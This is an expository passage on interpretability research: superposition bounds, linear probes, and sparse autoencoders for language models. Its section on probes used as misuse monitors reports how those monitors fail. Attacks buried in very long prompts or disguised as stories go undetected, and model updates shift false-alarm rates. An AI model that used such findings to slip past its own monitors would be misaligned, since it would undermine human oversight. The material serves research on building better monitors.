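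*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference in how many dimensions sparse optimisation and linear readouts need, using an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active. It gives about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and about 20,000 for linear readouts. A typical transformer width of 4,096 falls between the two. For N concepts with k active, these figures are k log(N/k) and (k²/log k) log(N/k), with natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1.

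This example shows how differently the two widths grow, but it doesn't establish that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear readouts, because the constants matter a great deal. At ε = 0.5, the random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs about 4k² log N/ε² dimensions, or 2.2 million, while giving each concept its own dimension would take only a million. Their lower bound holds only if ε is larger than √5 k^1.5/√N, which is 2.24 here, so it doesn't apply at ε = 0.5. Even a readout that always returned zero would never be off by more than 1. A second version of the bound, for concepts that are either present or absent, requires only k < √N, which the example satisfies, but it doesn't specify the constant either.

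### Why a bias and an activation function do not close the gap

Garg and colleagues prove that a readout of the form ReLU(⟨b_i, h⟩ + t_i) needs at least the same order of width as a linear readout, even though clipping helped so much in the one-dimensional example. Here ReLU is the same clipping at zero, and t_i is a constant, or bias. Suppose that the output has to be positive exactly when concept i is present. Because ReLU never decreases when its argument increases, the inner product ⟨b_i, h⟩ must be higher for every input with the concept than for every input without it, so a plain threshold on the inner product would work as well.

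The same lower bound on d applies to thresholds. If d is too small, some set of k active concepts raises the reading of an absent concept at least as high as it would be if that concept alone were active. No function of that single reading can then distinguish the two cases.

The one-dimensional example is consistent with this because it concerns average error, whereas Garg and colleagues study a guarantee that allows no failures. In the example, clipping fails whenever both concepts are active, but at p = 0.05 this happens on only one input in 400, so it barely affects the average.

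A decoder can get past the limit by combining readings. For instance, it might estimate the strongest concepts first, subtract their contributions from h, and then read the rest. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that transformers can provably carry out repeated corrections of this kind over several layers. A network could therefore use concepts that no linear readout recovers reliably, though this does not show that trained models do.

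### Typical inputs and worst cases

The lower bound assumes that someone inspects the directions and activates the k concepts that interfere most with one readout. Ordinary inputs are unlikely to activate such a set. If k overlaps of size 1/√d all have the same sign, they add up to k/√d, and keeping this small requires d to grow with k². If their signs are random, they add up to about √(k/d), so d only has to grow with k, times a logarithmic factor to get all N readings right.

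Vompa proves a guarantee of this kind. Fix any set of k concepts with strengths of at most 1, then draw all the directions at random. Without noise, the probability that any reading is off by ε or more is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2N/δ).

For a million concepts, 100 of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.2 million for the construction that covers every combination. The formula is still conservative. In simulations with up to 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a normal approximation predicted the failure rate more closely, especially when failures were rare.

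In a trained network, the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for concepts that are either present or absent. Each concept's readout uses that concept's own direction, a bias and clipping. If the total overlap between directions is close to the minimum and no pair overlaps unusually strongly, the readouts find exactly the right concepts on almost all random inputs, as long as k is well below d/log N. If the readouts must be correct for every combination of concepts, k can be only about √d.

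Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an exact worst-case test that anyone who knows the concept directions can compute. The readout for concept i is highest without i when the input contains the k other concepts whose directions overlap most positively with a_i, and lowest with i when the input also contains the k − 1 concepts that overlap most negatively. A suitable bias exists if the sum of those positive overlaps plus the absolute sum of those negative ones is less than |a_i|². The readouts work for every combination of up to k concepts exactly when this holds for all i.

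For the three arrows at 120 degrees, which have only negative overlaps, the sum is 0.5 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3, so a linear readout can recover any two active concepts but not all three. Another example has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every pair overlaps by 1/7 in absolute value. The test guarantees recovery for any three active concepts, but in one case with six active, the readouts still find all of them.

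The difference is much larger in a bigger space. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a rough calculation with this test gives a limit of only about six active concepts if every combination must be read correctly. With 100 active concepts chosen at random, the same readouts and a threshold of 0.7 would produce about seven errors in a million readings. So whether 4,096 dimensions are enough depends on whether a few errors matter.

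Li and colleagues replace "of order k log N" with a formula that has exact constants for random directions and random inputs. Applied to reading single concepts with k = 100, the formula implies that all million readings are probably right at a width of about 11,000 with a threshold of 0.5, or about 6,900 with the best threshold. Both widths are approximations for large k and N.

Their main subject is a layer that reads combinations, such as "concepts i and j are both active" for every pair. If the reading for one concept is far too high, many of the pairs that include it are misread together. Because errors come in these rare bursts, their average number can be large even though most inputs have none. When k is tiny compared with N, making the average number of errors approach zero takes twice the width needed to make an error-free result probable. For a million concepts and k = 100, however,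 their full formulas give between about 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions under either standard, depending mostly on the choice of threshold.

A network that computes in several stages also has to keep these errors from accumulating. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes theoretical constructions that do so by applying a threshold after each stage or adding an error-correcting layer.

Training appears to find representations that suit typical inputs. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important concepts, with an average of 50 active. Narrow networks gave some concepts no direction, even though all were equally frequent. Above a critical width, every concept had a direction. For N concepts with k active on average, this width grew in proportion to k log(N/k). Compressed sensing requires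 a width of the same order, but these networks decoded each concept with only a single clipped inner product. The match is less surprising given that training minimised the average error and a concept counted as represented even if its reading was imprecise. Above the critical width, the squared error still grew roughly with k²/d, where d is the network's width.

### Where real activations may depart from the theory

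Nobody knows k, the number of active concepts, for a real language model, and there may be no sharp line between active and inactive concepts. An activation could contain a few strong concepts and thousands of weak ones. Basis pursuit doesn't need k as an input, but it is guaranteed to recover the concepts exactly only if few enough are active. Otherwise, the many weak concepts act as noise on the readings of the strong ones.

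Unequal strengths also make weak concepts harder to read. The other active concepts cause interference of about √(Σ z_j²/d), which grows with their strengths. Ten concepts at strength 5 in 4,096 dimensions cause interference of about 0.25, enough to hide a concept at strength 0.2. Rescaling h, as normalisation layers do, doesn't help, because it scales signal and interference equally. Decoders that subtract the strongest concepts first have an advantage, and Vompa reports that they suit language models, where strengths fall off steeply from strongest to weakest.

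Noise and interference both reduce the margin for error. If they are independent, their variances add, so a width that is barely sufficient without noise will be insufficient with it. Vompa's guarantee also requires the noise in each entry of h to shrink in proportion to 1/√(log N), because with more readings, noise is more likely to cause an error in at least one of them. Sparse optimisation is fairly robust to noise. Under a somewhat stricter form of the restricted isometry property, its error stays proportional to the size of the noise.

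The results for typical inputs also assume that the directions of concepts are unrelated to which concepts occur together. In a trained network the two are probably related. If training separates the directions of concepts that often occur together, the formulas underestimate how well the readout works on ordinary text. If it places them close together, as with "December" and "Christmas", the readings may be wrong for unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

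Basis pursuit requires the concept directions a_i, and a linear readout requires a suitable b_i. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate both from data.

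## Training probes and judging what their scores show

Researchers usually find a readout direction by training a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression fitted on labelled examples to predict one named concept from a network's activations. A high score shows that the probe can predict the labels from the activations. But a probe can score well because it has memorised words, because it detects another property that often occurs with the concept, or because the concept can be predicted even from an untrained network's activations.

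### Making a probe

To train a probe for sarcasm, we collect sarcastic and sincere texts, label them, run the model on each one, and save the activation vectors at one layer. We can't tell from theory which layer is best, so researchers try several, or join the vectors from all layers into one long vector. We also need to reduce the vectors from a text's many token positions to one. We can use the vector at the last token, a natural choice because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text, or average the vectors over all positions.

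The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average vector of the sincere texts from the average vector of the sarcastic ones. If activations are weighted sums of concept directions, this difference of means is

mean(h | sarcastic) − mean(h | sincere) = Σ Δ_j a_j,

where Δ_j is the difference between the two groups in the average strength of concept j. If the groups differ only in sarcasm, the result is a multiple of sarcasm's own direction. The difference of means therefore estimates a concept direction a_i, which need not be the best readout b_i.

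Logistic regression estimates a readout. It gives each text a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = ⟨b, h⟩ + c, and adjusts b and the constant c to make the true labels as probable as possible. In the "cat" and "happy" example, a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, the difference of means is (1, 0). Reading along this direction gives 1.2 for a text with "happy" at strength 2 and no cat, but only 1 for a text with just "cat" at strength 1. Logistic regression can avoid this mistake by turning b towards (1, −0.75), where "happy" has no effect on the reading.

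The score has to come from texts the probe was not trained on. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If two sarcastic texts get readings of 0.9 and 0.4 and two sincere ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the sarcastic text has the higher reading in three of the four sarcastic-sincere pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

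Because AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, it can be perfect even when the gap between the two groups is tiny. A perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show that a layer of the network can combine the concept with another. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some pairs of perfectly separable concepts, no single MLP layer can make "both are present" linearly separable. A layer can combine the two concepts easily if each reading is always close to 0 or 1.

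### Memorisation and effort

Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard control for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. A probe could do well at this by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag, without using any grammatical information from the model. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

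A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags, and its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could learn almost any labelling of words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

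Researchers still use this control, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task itself rather than using information already in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random tag, which conflicts with the control's assumption that activations hold no information about these tags.

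Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort the labels take to learn, as well as how accurate the probe ends up. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender transmits a small first batch without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
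2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

The total number of bits is the description length. It is short if the probe predicts well after a few examples. Randomly assigned tags take many more bits, because the probe cannot predict the tag of a word it hasn't been trained on.

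On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better. But the description length was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with probes of ten different sizes and shapes. Eight of the probes scored higher on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter description length.

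### Cues that accompany the concept

Neither control detects a probe that has learned a real concept other than the intended one. Suppose 80% of the cat texts in a training set are happy, compared with 20% of the others. The difference of means is then a_cat + 0.6 a_happy, or (1.36, 0.48). Along this direction, a cat text that isn't happy scores 1.36 and a happy text without a cat scores 1.2, so a little noise makes them hard to tell apart.

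If the probe correctly classifies only half of the texts with just one of the two properties, it can still reach 90% accuracy on a held-out set with the same mix, because four fifths of the texts have both properties or neither. On a test set containing only the mismatched texts, its accuracy would drop to 50%. The control for surface cues is therefore a shifted test set, in which the cue no longer predicts the concept or the texts come from a different source.

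Scores can fall sharply on such tests even when the model stays the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for standard probes trained on the MATH dataset of mathematics problems and tested on another, GSM8K. Describing each activation relative to a set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.75. On average, the same change did not improve probes trained on one of two datasets of harmful content and tested on the other.

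### What untrained layers provide

To find out how much of a score depends on the network's training, researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised all the layers above them. A part-of-speech probe scored 91.3% on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the first randomised layer and 97.8% on the trained version of that layer. Mixing in the neighbouring words through random weights therefore added 4.4 points, and training the layer added about two more. The description lengths differed more, at 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one.

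A layer with random weights can also make new concepts readable. Hänni and colleagues consider a layer whose input records which concepts are present, with only a few present at once. The layer's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the layer sets negative results to zero. They prove that if the layer is wide enough, linear readouts can compute whether both concepts in each pair are present, to within a chosen error ε. For a fixed number of active concepts, the required width grows roughly with 1/ε² but only very slowly with the total number of concepts, even though 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs.

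The readout for concepts 1 and 2 uses the signs of the random weights. In about half of the neurons, the weights for the two concepts have the same sign, and in the rest they have opposite signs. The readout subtracts the average output of the opposite-sign neurons from that of the same-sign neurons. If only concept 1 is present, the two averages are about equal, because the weight for concept 2 doesn't affect the outputs. If both are present, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others. For weights with a standard deviation of 1 and no other active concepts, the average is then about 0.80 in the same-sign neurons and 0.33 in the others. Rescaling the difference gives a reading close to 1 when both concepts are present and close to 0 otherwise. Other active concepts add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

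After one wide random layer, the same readout works for "the tenses match", which no linear classifier could read from the two original entries. So a probe's success on a compound concept such as "is in French and is a question" does not necessarily show that training built the concept or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the effect of random layers could explain a 2024 finding by Marks that probes on language models can read arbitrary XORs ("one or the other, but not both"). If AND is readable, so is XOR, because XOR equals z_1 + z_2 minus twice the AND.

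The theorem doesn't give the width needed in practice, so it can't be used to tell whether a given probe result arose this way. One way to check is to train the same probe for many arbitrary pairs of concepts, and on a randomised copy of the layer. If "French question" is no easier to read than the arbitrary pairs, its score is not evidence that the model treats it as a concept.

A network needs far more width to compute many chosen compounds for its own later use than to store them. When few concepts are active at once, storing N of them can take a width of only order log N. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing N chosen ANDs takes at least order √(N log N) neurons. The weights need order N log N bits to specify which pairs to combine. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of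 bits, n² must be at least of order N log N. For a million ANDs, with natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1, storage takes a width of 14 and computation about 3,700. The random layer doesn't contradict this bound, because the pairs are specified in the readouts, which are outside the network, rather than in the layer's weights.

### When a probe finds nothing

Even when a concept is present, a probe can miss it because of the limits on linear recovery, a poor choice of layer or position, or a poor method of combining positions.

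In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they averaged a linear probe's readings over all tokens, it missed 99.13% of the attacks they had placed in very long prompts. Another linear probe, trained the same way but scored by the highest value of a short moving average, missed only 1.73%.

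The attacks were therefore detectable in individual stretches of text, but averaging over the whole prompt had diluted them. If an attack takes up 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, it contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. However, the moving average also raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

### Probes as monitors

AI companies use probes to watch for misuse because probes add very little computation, since they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier takes about 8 billion.

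A monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and AUROC doesn't show how well any one threshold works. Suppose the readings for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the AUROC is 0.98. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless requests then catches only about 43% of harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests produce about 43 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A probe can also reach a high AUROC by responding to a surface cue. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content.

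Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They trained the probes in the table below on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on different kinds of text. Their preferred probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. The attention probe takes one weighted average over the whole prompt. For comparison, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify each request. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as stories.

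| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
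| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The preferred probe matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks and did better on long ones, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks. It also wrongly flagged 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions, which resemble attacks much more closely than ordinary requests do. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

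Probes take less compute and language models are more robust, so Kramár and colleagues also combined them, sending a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive. Sending about 8% of requests gave a lower measured error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used these findings in deploying probes in its Gemini products.

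Anthropic's system also has two stages. A linear probe reads activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received, so the low final rate is little evidence of how the probe would perform alone.

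In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public dataset. At that threshold, the probe missed about 1.4% of a collection of human-written attacks, close to the rate for a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Its errors also overlapped less with theirs, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

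A probe can also go out of date when developers update the model it reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four kinds of monitor on two models after 12 kinds of routine update, without retraining the monitors. Performance dropped sharply in 57.1% of cases for monitors that detect private information, but this rate depended strongly on the concept being monitored.

A model update can change a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold without affecting AUROC. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and an update raises every reading by half a standard deviation. AUROC doesn't change because the readings stay in the same order. But if the readings are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.5%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that false-alarm rates moved under publicly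 released updates while AUROC changed little. Checking AUROC after each update missed most of the failures, while estimating the false-alarm rate at the existing threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

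## Separating activations into a sparse dictionary of concepts

Training a probe requires someone to name a concept and label examples of it, but dictionary learning requires neither. Given a large collection of activation vectors, it looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of these directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs have produced millions of latents, many of which people can label. But an SAE can score well on the standard tests even when most of its directions differ from those of the underlying concepts.

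### Learning directions and strengths together

In the formula h = Σ z_i a_i, we observe only h, and many combinations of directions and strengths fit it equally well. In a plane, for instance, every vector is a weighted sum of any two directions that aren't parallel. Sparsity narrows the choice. If each input contains either "cat" or "happy" but never both, the activations lie along two lines. Only a dictionary with a direction along each line can describe every activation with a single concept.

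An SAE has m latents. Latent i has a readout direction b_i, a constant t_i and its own direction â_i, where the hat marks an estimate. The encoder computes the latent's activation value,

ẑ_i = ReLU(⟨b_i, h⟩ + t_i),

and the decoder adds up the directions to get a reconstruction, ĥ = c + Σ ẑ_i â_i, where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ ẑ_i |â_i|.

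The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. This second term includes the length |â_i| because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking ẑ_i and lengthening â_i.

The main variants differ in how they make the activation values sparse:

- A ReLU SAE uses the formulas above.
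- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activation values on each input and sets the rest to zero. (BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.)
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

Latents come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used up to 15 such texts per latent. They then gave the description to a second copy of the model and asked it to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of the 100 texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

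A label can be wrong even when the latent tracks a clear concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that separated Italian from non-Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989, but was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### The dictionaries from Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 it was still unclear whether SAEs would work on large models. The Anthropic team's previous study had used a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues then trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

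Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents, so the largest SAE had only about four times as many working latents as the middle one, despite being eight times its size.

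The working latents included ones for brain science, tourist attractions, transit infrastructure and errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. The rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be to contain a dedicated latent for it.

To check the labels of selected latents, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each label fitted the text that activated the latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Because the ratings covered only text that activated the latent, they can't show how often the concept appears without activating it. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents captured the computations of the model they were studying.

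### One pass or many steps

An SAE reads all its latents in a single pass, with the same readouts for every input. In a ReLU SAE, each reading is a clipped inner product plus a constant, which is the form that Garg and colleagues proved needs at least the same order of width as a linear readout. Sparse coding instead searches for the best strengths separately for each input. Given a dictionary, it minimises

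½ |h − Σ z_i â_i|² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The three arrows at 120 degrees show the difference. When concepts 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, clipping returns only 0.5 for each. Doubling the readouts would correct this, but they would then return 2 for a concept active alone at strength 1. No choice of readout and constant gives the right strength both when a concept is active alone and when it is active with either of the others.

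An iterative method starts with all strengths at zero. At each step, it compares its current reconstruction with h and uses the difference to correct every strength at once. With a negligible λ, no negative strengths and a suitable step size, its estimates for the two active concepts are 0.33, then 0.56, then 0.70, and they approach 1. The estimate for the third concept stays at zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, a faster version of this method that typically takes 100 to 300 steps per input.

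Sparse coding can also learn the dictionary. Classical dictionary learning alternates between solving for the strengths with the directions fixed and improving the directions with the strengths fixed.

### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how these methods handle familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. They generated activations from known random directions, with k concepts active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data. Training inputs without concept 1 could combine any of the other concepts.

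The task was to predict whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5. A method can do well on the training data by detecting the concepts that usually accompany concept 1, but the held-out combinations lack those concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to each method's estimated strengths. They also matched the estimates one-to-one with the true concepts and averaged the correlations, so a perfect method scores 1.

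The problem was solvable. FISTA predicted the label with about 97% accuracy on held-out combinations when it had the true dictionary, a setup Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the oracle. This accuracy held for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. The average correlation was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on held-out ones.

SAEs did much worse than classical dictionary learning, and more data didn't help them. With 100 concepts, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation for classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On held-out combinations, classical dictionary learning predicted the label with 88% accuracy and a linear probe with 68%. Every SAE did worse than the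 probe.

An SAE could fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder reads the right ones badly. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This improved some measures only modestly, and the correlations stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning, which found its own directions, reached 0.75 to 0.95. The SAEs' learned directions had about the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. This is good evidence that the dictionary is the main problem, since even a much better encoder helped little.

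The TopK SAE was an exception at small scale. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary alone supported a correlation of about 0.87. Its encoder was weaker, because only about half of the latents it activated matched concepts that were present. Classical dictionary learning reached a correlation of 0.94 within five rounds when it started from the SAE's dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds when it started from random directions.

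With 5,000 concepts, neither approach found the right directions. The cosines were only 0.2 to 0.35, and just 3% of the latents that the TopK SAE activated were correct. These runs used only 5,000 training inputs with ten concepts active in each, so each concept appeared in about ten inputs. A shortage of data may therefore explain part of the failure. SAEs for language models train on far more data. For example, Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens.

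Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets. They fitted a classifier to each method's output and averaged the accuracies over the datasets.

| Model | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Linear probe on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (2,048 latents) | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B (16,384 latents) | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

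On Gemma 2 2B, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 points on each model, and on Pythia-70M this was about the size of the variation between runs. These datasets don't have held-out combinations of concepts either. The results show that per-input optimisation is practical with 16,384 latents, but not whether the failure on new combinations also occurs in language models.

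### Splitting and absorption

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces a latent for a broad concept with several latents for narrower ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on 88% to 100% of the inputs beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were each active on 78% to 89% of the inputs with their own prefix and on almost none of the others.

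The larger dictionary still had a latent that looked like a general one for "a". It was active on every "ah" input, but on only 24% of "ab" inputs, 34% of "ap" inputs and 39% of "as" inputs, so anyone using it to detect "a" would miss most inputs of those three kinds. This is called absorption. The latent for a broad concept is inactive on inputs that a narrower latent covers, because the narrower latent's direction already includes part of the broad concept's direction.

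The sparsity penalty encourages both effects. Suppose the directions for "begins with a" and "begins with ab" are at right angles, and both concepts have strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging the two concepts into one latent still frees one of the k places.

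Peng and colleagues found that the general latent returned in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, where it was active on at least 93% of the inputs with each prefix. That SAE could use 128 latents per input, compared with 32 for the smaller ones. When the smaller SAEs could also use 128, the general latent was no longer lost. In this example, it was therefore probably lost mainly because the limit on active latents was too tight.

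### Different runs and unexplained residue

SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different latents, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Dictionaries also vary with the training data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and compared them in pairs. Depending on the pair, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15%.

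Every SAE also leaves a residue, h − ĥ. If the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained 65% of the variance, the residue was typically about 59% as long as the activation's deviation from its average, since √0.35 is 0.59. The residue could contain noise, concepts that the dictionary lacks, or structure that isn't a sparse sum.

A small residue doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with 20 concepts active on average. They counted a direction as found if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all the concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9%. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of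 the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them belonging to the most common concepts.

In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, sparse optimisation needed a width of about 2k log(N/k), which is 203 here. This test was hard because only about half that width was available. Even someone with the true dictionary might have been unable to recover the concepts' strengths. But the TopK SAE's success shows that the data were enough to determine the concepts' directions, at least when the concepts were equally common.

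### Scores from nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues then tested how well SAEs score when training can't freely choose their directions. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In others, they fixed either the directions or the encoder's readouts at random values.

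The probing scores in the table are the accuracy of classifiers that use the one or five latents most relevant to a concept. The editing test transfers latent values between inputs, for example to change the country that the model associates with Paris but not the language. Its score is higher when the edit makes the intended change and when it has no side effects.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
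|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Readouts fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

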